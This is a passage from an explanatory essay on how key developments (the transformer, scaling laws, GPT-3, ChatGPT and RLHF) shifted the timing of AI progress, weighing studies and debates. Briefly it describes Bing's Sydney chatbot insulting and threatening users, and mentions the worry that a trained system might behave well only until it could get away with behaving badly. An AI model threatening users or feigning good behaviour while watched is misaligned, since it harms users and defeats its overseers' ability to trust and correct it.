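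They started with ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included better ways to represent word order, keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and adjust the parameters. Most saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

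Published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better text selection, added a further gain of less than tenfold. The total gain for small models was about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

*loss above the minimum = A × C^(−α)*

*C* is training compute. The minimum is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster as compute grew.

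The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 units of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the exponent.

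The other scale-dependent gain came from balancing data against model size. The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow by about the same factor. The two recipes perform similarly in small training runs and diverge only in large ones, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests is one reason the mistake lasted two years.

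Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total. Small models gained much less. By the same reconstruction, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware progress if chips doubled in efficiency every two years.

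Scale dependence also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Suppose a company trains the same modern design each year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything new, and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The runs in the table are about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. When the curves were constrained to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17-fold to more than two-million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the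 gain in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the 3,360-fold total. The total has also changed between versions of the study, and Tadepalli quotes an earlier figure of 6,930.

The comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap. Even so, the measured 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains are hard to reconcile with a total gain of only threefold, so Whitfill's ninefold correction is probably too large if applied to everything.

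Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, reviewed both criticisms in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating and the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues heroic, though he found the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive. He guessed that the gain was about 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50, counting the training that follows next-word prediction. He suspected that much of this gain came from better data.

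The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested that idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it can't show how much the transformer mattered. The results suggest that progress after 2019 depended less on brilliant designs than on filtering web pages, which many groups could do. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones.

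### Whether compute leads people to ideas

If most efficiency gains appear only with large amounts of compute, then much of what looks like a steady supply of inventions came from growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It also cites research in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, brings larger savings at larger scales, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a fixed twofold gain.

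Larger training runs also make good designs easier to notice. A new network that barely beats a well-tuned old one in a small test may win easily in a large one. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would look far better than an LSTM at the scale of 2026, so the idea could not have stayed undiscovered for very long. This is a strong reason to think something like the transformer would have arrived eventually, but a weaker one to think it would have arrived by 2018 or 2019, when training runs were much smaller.

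*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may also have looked for scale-dependent methods because they expected more compute. With fixed budgets, they might have worked harder on finding methods for small models, and found more. In that case, the 155-fold figure understates what they could have achieved without larger training runs.

All of this favours the trend argument, but the table also contains the best evidence for the contingency argument. Nearly three-quarters of the reconstructed gain came from one design that one company published. If that company had missed it, the delay would have depended on how close anyone else was to finding it.

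### What the transformer added

The transformer's central operation, attention, was not new. Translation researchers had used it since 2014 to let a network look back at any word of the original sentence. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network can learn to give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it". In symbols:

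*Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values for all the words, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of each key, stops the scores from becoming so large that learning stalls.

Earlier translation systems usually added attention to a recurrent network such as an LSTM. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so much of a GPU sits idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and let every word attend to every other word at once. Its design, the transformer, ran several attention operations side by side so each could pick up a different kind of relationship, and added a signal marking each word's position. During training, the network could process a whole sentence in parallel. Comparisons in FLOP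 don't count the time this saves, so they probably understate the transformer's practical advantage.

Vaswani and colleagues compared translations from English to German by BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations:

| System | Basic design | BLEU | Training compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | Convolution | 23.75 | Not reported |
| GNMT | LSTM with attention | 24.6 | 23 |
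| ConvS2S | Convolution with attention | 25.16 | 9.6 |
| Transformer, small | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | Attention only | 28.4 | 23 |

The small transformer beat ConvS2S at translating English to German with about a third of the compute. From English to French, however, it scored 38.1 BLEU against 40.46 for ConvS2S, and only the large transformer beat ConvS2S. The results were impressive, but other groups could have caught up. The large model needed only eight GPUs for three and a half days, which many universities could have arranged.

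### Rivals in 2016 and 2017, and later designs

Other researchers were already trying to get rid of word-by-word processing. DeepMind published ByteNet in 2016, and Facebook published ConvS2S in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper. Both used convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours and can process all parts of a sentence in parallel. In these models, the number of steps needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them, while a transformer connects any two words in one step.

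Researchers had also used self-attention, which relates the words of a text to each other, for reading comprehension and summarisation. The remaining step was to build a whole translation system from it. That step looks fairly small, and *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the design gradually from much simpler language models, but the steps are easier to find when one already knows the final design.

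The team's recollections suggest that the transformer's invention was less certain. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, had trouble persuading colleagues to pursue it. Early versions only matched LSTMs. Then Noam Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project, joined it and rewrote the code, and results improved sharply. Without that accident, the group might have published a weaker paper or given up. Another group would probably have tried something similar, but perhaps not in 2017.

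If nobody had ever found a substitute for the transformer, the delay could have been about four years, the time that compute growing 4.1-fold a year would take to make up a 352-fold loss. The 2024 estimate for the transformer was only 7.2-fold, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, and compute could make up that loss in about 17 months. Either delay would have been longer if companies had seen less reason to pay for larger models. A late substitute would have recovered part of the lost time, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute and training runs would have been larger by then.

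Later designs suggest that networks can also benefit from scale without attention. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a network that keeps a compact running memory but can still be trained in parallel on GPUs. They reported that a version with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024 Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and his colleagues presented xLSTM, an improved LSTM that was competitive with transformers at up to about a billion parameters. Such models have more trouble than transformers recalling exact details from a long text, so some developers combine them with attention.

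These designs came six or seven years after the transformer, and their inventors had learned from it, so they don't show that a substitute would have appeared in 2018. But because researchers without transformers would have kept improving recurrent networks, the designs show that Gundlach and colleagues' older LSTM underestimates how well AI would have done. According to NVIDIA's account of an event, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines, saying "We could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine", but that it would have been a pain.

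### Google's decision to publish

Google let the team publish within weeks of finishing the work, and the researchers also released code. The company filed for patents but did not use them to block competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, soon suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the design, and OpenAI presented the first GPT model in 2018.

Secrecy would have slowed OpenAI more than it slowed Google. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the general point that a company can slow the developers behind it by keeping its innovations from spreading, but that they still gain on the leader in the long run if some progress remains public. In 2017 much was public, including attention and Facebook's parallel translation system.

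Google would also have had trouble keeping the transformer secret. One of the eight researchers behind it had left the company before the paper appeared, and the other seven left later, several to found AI companies. Someone who knew that attention worked without recurrence could have explained the main idea to a new employer in an afternoon, though building a working model would have taken longer.

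Google on its own might not have hurried to use the design. Around the time of publication, Shazeer suggested that the company abandon its search index and train a huge transformer, an idea that even a co-author considered ridiculous. Uszkoreit has since said that Google could realistically have built something like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. If Google had kept the transformer secret and still moved slowly, large language models might have come later for everyone. If it had recognised the design's potential, secrecy could have given it a long lead without much changing when those models arrived.

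Withholding "Attention Is All You Need" alone would probably have delayed other companies by a year or two. To delay them longer, Google would also have had to withhold later work such as BERT, a transformer it published in 2018 that researchers everywhere quickly adopted. That would have meant keeping a whole line of research secret at a time when Google attracted researchers partly by letting them publish.

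## GPT-3 and the decision to spend more

By 2019 Google could probably have trained a model like GPT-3, but it had no strong reason to spend millions of dollars on a single language model. Research on scaling was starting to provide one, but few people acted on it until OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.

### What researchers knew about scaling

The Chinese search company Baidu measured the benefits of scale more than two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four areas, the error followed a power law:

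*error = a × m^(−b)*

Here *m* is the amount of training data, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the task. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. For models that predicted the next word, *b* was about 0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by about 4.4%. Halving the error would have taken nearly 40,000 times as much data.

A funder could have found this encouraging or discouraging. Hestness and colleagues saw scaling as a safer way to improve a network than searching for a new design, which they thought often depended on "unreliable epiphany". But their experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and they still ran short of compute for the largest datasets. Their language models were also recurrent networks, which seem to gain less from scale than transformers do.

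OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in 2019. It could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, but it often failed. On one test of factual knowledge, it answered only 4% of the questions correctly.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported power laws for transformers trained at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Given enough data, the loss depended on the number of parameters, *N*:

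*loss = (constant ÷ N)^0.076*

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, so a developer could enlarge a familiar design without inventing a new one.

Kaplan and colleagues noted in a footnote that another group had published similar predictions just after they finished, and *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes that group's work at length. The discoveries at Baidu and OpenAI were not fully independent, since Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had worked at Baidu on a speech system whose errors fell in much the same way. Even so, somebody else would probably have published scaling laws for language models by 2020 or 2021 if OpenAI had not.

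### Why someone had to pay for a test

The scaling laws predicted a model's loss, but customers pay for models that do useful tasks well. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at those tasks. Their largest model also had less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters, so GPT-3 was far outside the range they had tested.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that the curves had to flatten eventually. Its laws for compute and data contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so at least one had to fail by then, though the paper cautioned that this figure could be ten times too high or too low. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well within that range.

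Some researchers thought the gains were already running out. Microsoft's largest model had 17 billion parameters, about twice as many as Nvidia's, but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. One group concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) quoted this opinion and disagreed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented GPT-3. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 86% on LAMBADA, against a previous best of 68%. It also set a record on a trivia test, though it did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute increased another hundredfold. The blogger Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, Gwern included,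 were surprised that such a large increase in size had not brought diminishing returns.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run. Experiments and failed attempts brought the estimated total to about $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million. Brown and colleagues found a bug that had left some test questions in the training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

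Later developers took less of a risk. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

### How early GPT-3 was

Cottier's study is still one of the few attempts to measure how much a single model changed the pace of AI. Cottier estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, judging only by what they knew just before it appeared. The answer was 11 months after its actual publication, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. It is a weighted average of three estimates:

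| Method | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |
| Weighted average | 11 months | 100% |

For the first method, Cottier extended five trend lines from Epoch AI's data on earlier models until they reached GPT-3's compute. The lines reached it between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3 appeared, with an average of 25 months. Without the 75-month line, which Cottier considered very noisy, the average is 19 months. These lines predict the compute of a typical notable model, but GPT-3 was one of the most expensive of its time, so the method probably exaggerates how early it was.

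The second method corrects for this. The largest models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend line predicted, so Cottier looked for the date when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3 was published. This is a better comparison, but Cottier chose the factor of ten by looking at the graph, and excluded a Google translation system that was much further above the line.

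The third estimate is an offhand remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab, who thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". It concerns GPT-3's effect on other labs, not the date when people expected such a model.

The combined interval is too narrow. Cottier gave each estimate a margin of ten months either way, based on one standard deviation of the trend-line results. That would normally cover about two-thirds of cases, not 90%. Cottier then averaged the three estimates as if their errors were independent, although the first two use the same data. The resulting interval even excludes the two-month estimate, which Cottier weighted most heavily. If we treat the three estimates as rival answers and keep the same margins, the interval runs from about six months late to two and a half years early.

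The sizes of earlier models give a rough check on the 11-month estimate. Brown and colleagues list language models that grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, a 170-fold increase in about 20 months. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around November 2020, which makes GPT-3 about six months early. Parameters are a poor substitute for compute, but this suggests the estimate may be somewhat high.

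### GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind

A model can arrive earlier than expected without speeding up other developers, so Cottier separately estimated how much knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up scaling at Google and DeepMind. The estimate was six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier started from the 11-month figure and reduced it because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had not found GPT-3 surprising. The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

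There is good evidence that rivals were already close. Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, used about a third as much compute as GPT-3. Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale, but couldn't say when. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues started scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

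On the other hand, no other company announced a comparable model until May 2021, when Naver, a South Korean company, presented HyperClova. Meta later produced a trained copy of GPT-3 in only 78 days, so a rival already working on a similar model in early 2020 should have finished well before May 2021. DeepMind had finished its model, Gopher, by then but kept it private. A later commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, wrote that both DeepMind and Google Brain had moved "enormously towards scaling since May 2020".

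Irving's evidence is also more informative about GPT-3's influence than about OpenAI's. Irving had argued for the push on language models soon after arriving from OpenAI, so DeepMind might have built Gopher at nearly the same time if OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, but perhaps much later if OpenAI had never existed.

Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute for a model like GPT-3, but held back because they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably scaling would improve it. OpenAI was willing to pay for one before anyone had answered those questions. Root Nodes' *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* suggests one motive: OpenAI "had something to prove" because in 2019 people commonly saw it as a company without a clear focus.

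Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since given a similar account. He said in a talk at Stanford in December 2025, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, that after publishing the transformer Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", and that "OpenAI ran with it". The admission is fairly credible because people rarely claim mistakes they didn't make. But Brin retired in 2019 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), so he was not running the company when OpenAI published GPT-3.

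Sam Altman has said that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). His claim is more about who would have led the field than when the technology would have arrived.

### How the result spread

The most important thing competitors learned about GPT-3 was that it worked. Its paper also gave practical details, such as the settings that control how fast a network learns. Cottier estimated that publishing these settings saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the compute, because finding good settings takes many trial runs.

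Shared software helped too. In September 2019, Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, a program for splitting a large language model across many GPUs. Meta and several smaller developers later built on it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to give the program away, since it encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips.

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and did not announce it with the usual blog post. For about six weeks after its release, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began to post examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Cottier ranked publicity as the factor that did most to speed up similar projects, but was unsure how much it influenced the leading labs.

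Smaller groups needed others to pay for their computing. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, wanted to copy GPT-3. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, gave it free computing time in return for a test of CoreWeave's hardware. EleutherAI built a model with 20 billion parameters but could not get enough GPUs for a full copy. French research agencies provided €3 million of computing for BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size.

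Each contribution made the next project easier, which Cottier called a "diffusion cascade". Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of Rethink Priorities' estimate for the original. The cost fell partly because Nvidia's newer chips were up to six times as efficient, and partly because of shared software and published methods.

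Most of this probably affected the date of AGI less than the initial news did. Sponsored computing let small groups reach the level the leaders had reached in 2020. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published after such a delay would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had their own code.

### One jump or years of faster growth

We can't tell from Cottier's figures how much GPT-3 changed the date of AGI. If OpenAI just trained one large model early, and the industry then waited for the usual trend to catch up, later models would have arrived on schedule and AGI would come hardly any sooner. If Google and DeepMind instead moved all their later projects forward by six months, AGI could arrive up to six months earlier.

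The effect would be larger if GPT-3 persuaded companies to increase their spending faster for years. Suppose that without GPT-3, training compute had grown 2.5-fold rather than fivefold a year for three years. Models would then have had an eighth of the compute, a delay of about 11 months with effective compute growing tenfold a year. Six years of slower growth would have caused a delay of nearly two years, even if algorithms had improved just as fast.

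*Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that GPT-3's cost, which it put at $5 million, was insignificant for a large technology company, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Growth was slower. PaLM, which Google announced almost two years after GPT-3, used about eight times as much compute.

The growth rates also give no sign that GPT-3 made compute grow faster. Before GPT-3, compute for language models grew about sixfold a year in the data that Cottier used, or about 13-fold a year counting only the most recent years. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though its estimate covers a somewhat different set of models.

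A steady growth rate becomes harder to pay for as training runs get larger. Going from a $1 million training run to a $5 million one requires one enthusiastic executive, while going from $100 million to $500 million may require new investors. Growth could have slowed after 2020 if nobody had shown that larger models were worth the money. In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, Karen Hao describes scaling as self-fulfilling. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, she argues that each new model outperformed the last and so attracted the investment to build a larger one. If she is right, GPT-3 helped keep growth going, but so did every later success, including ChatGPT.

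### Scaling as a choice

Wink (2025) quotes the claim in *Empire of AI* that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". In the interview *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Hao points out that researchers could have worked on algorithms that need less data and compute. She argues that OpenAI chose scale because it saw AGI as a race that only one company could win, and better algorithms would have taken longer.

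If she is right that the alternative was slower, the choice brought the date forward. But she overstates her case when she tells Drilled that scaling had no scientific basis, because Baidu and OpenAI had both measured its benefits before GPT-3. That evidence gave OpenAI a reasonable basis for an expensive experiment, though it didn't show that larger models would be useful, let alone lead to AGI.

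The two approaches were also less separate than Hao suggests. Demis Hassabis told Big Technology that he had always thought AI needed both maximum scale and new ideas. DeepMind had already used large amounts of compute for its game-playing programs but was slower to do so for language.

The trend argument is strongest on what would have happened if OpenAI had not trained GPT-3. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each trained a model larger than GPT-2 by February 2020, so the industry was already moving towards GPT-3's size. Training a model that large was also getting cheaper. A company unwilling to risk $12 million on the experiment in 2020 could have run it for a few million dollars in 2022, even without all the software and published methods that followed GPT-3. It therefore seems plausible that OpenAI brought GPT-3 itself forward by several months to a year and a half. A much longer speed-up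 would require several rich companies to have kept turning down the experiment as its cost fell.

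## ChatGPT and the investment that followed

GPT-3 had shown AI companies what scaling could do, but in late 2022 most people had never used a large language model. Developers could pay for access to OpenAI's models and build them into their own software. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was free and worked like a messaging app, so anyone could try it. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. Its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster in 20 years.

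### Alarm at Google and money from Microsoft

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Demis Hassabis for more than 30 hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which therefore tells the story largely from the side of DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival. In a talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that DeepMind had not worried much about OpenAI until ChatGPT. He recalled visiting Hassabis while the chatbot was going viral and hearing him say "this is war", and that OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, the book places a similar remark five months later, so it isn't clear how quickly DeepMind became alarmed.

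In April 2023, within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory. He said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). Mallaby credits it with letting Google overtake OpenAI in two and a half years. This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what Google did, but weaker evidence that it changed the date of AGI, because part of the effect was to help Google catch up with models OpenAI already had.

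Rivals also thought OpenAI had broken an informal restraint. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, reports that DeepMind and Anthropic had hesitated to release chatbots that might give offensive or false answers, and that they saw OpenAI's release as opportunistic and unfair. Mallaby writes in his book that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". He also reports that OpenAI hurried the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If that is right, the exact date was largely an accident, though OpenAI might well have released a chatbot a few months later anyway.

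Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, and added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February. The partnership predated ChatGPT. Microsoft had first invested in 2019, and in October 2022 newspapers reported that the companies were discussing more money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had seen GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and the company was testing an early version of the Bing chatbot before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT probably made Microsoft move faster and spend more than it had planned.

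Each company then had a reason to spend because its competitors were spending. Silicon Canals quotes Pichai as explaining that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A company that reasons this way will respond to a rival's larger budget by raising its own, so a single successful product can affect spending for years.

### Why a safety method came under suspicion

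OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Paul Christiano explains why he had worked on it. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system act as people want was to train it on human judgments of its actions. He expected this to fail in some cases, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the basic method was too expensive to be practical, so few people were interested in fixing its deeper problems. Christiano wanted to get it working so that research on those problems could start.

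Christiano first tried to apply the method to language models in mid-2017, using LSTMs, but the work did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and a later group turned the results into a product.

Critics object to RLHF because it makes models do what people want, and people will pay for that. Developers can also use RLHF to train a model not to insult people or give dangerous advice, which matters a great deal to a large company worried about its reputation.

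Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and that companies would certainly have adopted it once it became important. He compared keeping AI inconvenient in order to slow it down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this would put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed AI up, but not among the top ten.

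### The estimates of Habryka and Christiano

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He replied that the chatbot had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. His figure refers to investment across the whole field and is separate from Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI.

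Christiano objected that this left too little room for other causes. The transformer, GPT-3, Google's caution and the existence of OpenAI itself had also affected investment, and if each got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. Another reader pointed out that such effects can add up to more than the whole. If two founders would each have given up without the other, the whole company depended on each of them. Christiano later conceded a related point in Habryka's favour. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of the effects add up, rather than the effects themselves.

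They came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including research inside companies like Google. He guessed that investment typically varied by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. Attributing $10 billion of this to ChatGPT would give it a share of 8–20%, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

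Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment by 2–5%. He thought this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would count three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the competition between companies far more than the average figures suggested. When UBS published its estimate of ChatGPT's users, he raised his estimate of the chatbot's impact by half, which would increase the $10 billion to $15 billion.

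The formula for a one-off increase, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, gives smaller numbers than either man's final estimate:

| Assumption | Increase in effective compute | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of $200–500 billion | 2–5% | 3–8 days |
| The same money, counting 3–5 times as much | 6–25% | 9 days to 5 weeks |
| $15 billion, counting 3–5 times as much | 9–38% | 2–7 weeks |

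So even Habryka's larger figure for the money accounts for less than 8 weeks. The rest of his estimate depends on the chance that ChatGPT changed the race itself. His multiplier is at least in the right direction, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the companies at the frontier. But he had little evidence for "three to five", and he called a similar earlier figure a random guess.

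### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect if OpenAI had used supervised training, a much simpler method than RLHF, to make it imitate good conversations written by people. He thought the effect owed more to the free chat interface and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka thought good example conversations would have been harder to produce, and that imitation gave developers less control over what a chatbot said. He argued that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker.

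Comparing two models that OpenAI sold to developers gave a partial test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002. A developer who used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002. Another reader had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better the day it was released.

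The comparison has three weaknesses. OpenAI used human ratings to train both models, so the comparison can't show what a chatbot would have been like without them. The two models may also have learned from different text. And models that differ modestly in average quality could differ greatly in how often their output embarrasses the company that owns them. Gwern argued that standard tests are a poor guide to how a model will perform once hostile users try to provoke it.

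In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and quickly trained it on sample conversations, without RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4, and did not mention RLHF when it described the training. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. By the beginning of March a manager on the project had said that new versions of the chatbot used RLHF.

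That part of Habryka's prediction held up, but Sydney is a poor test of how well supervised training can work. Even 002 repeated itself less than Sydney did, which suggests that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also search the web, where users deliberately posted text to provoke it. Microsoft kept offering it to more people despite these problems, so "unviable" was an exaggeration. RLHF probably did more to make chatbots safer to release than to improve their best answers. That could matter a lot to a cautious company like Google, but OpenAI might have been willing to release a rougher chatbot.

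They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that no other leading lab had built its own RLHF system in the years after GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which in September 2022 described a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving helped lead that work, so it doesn't show that people with no connection to OpenAI would have done the same. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have left RLHF alone if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI.

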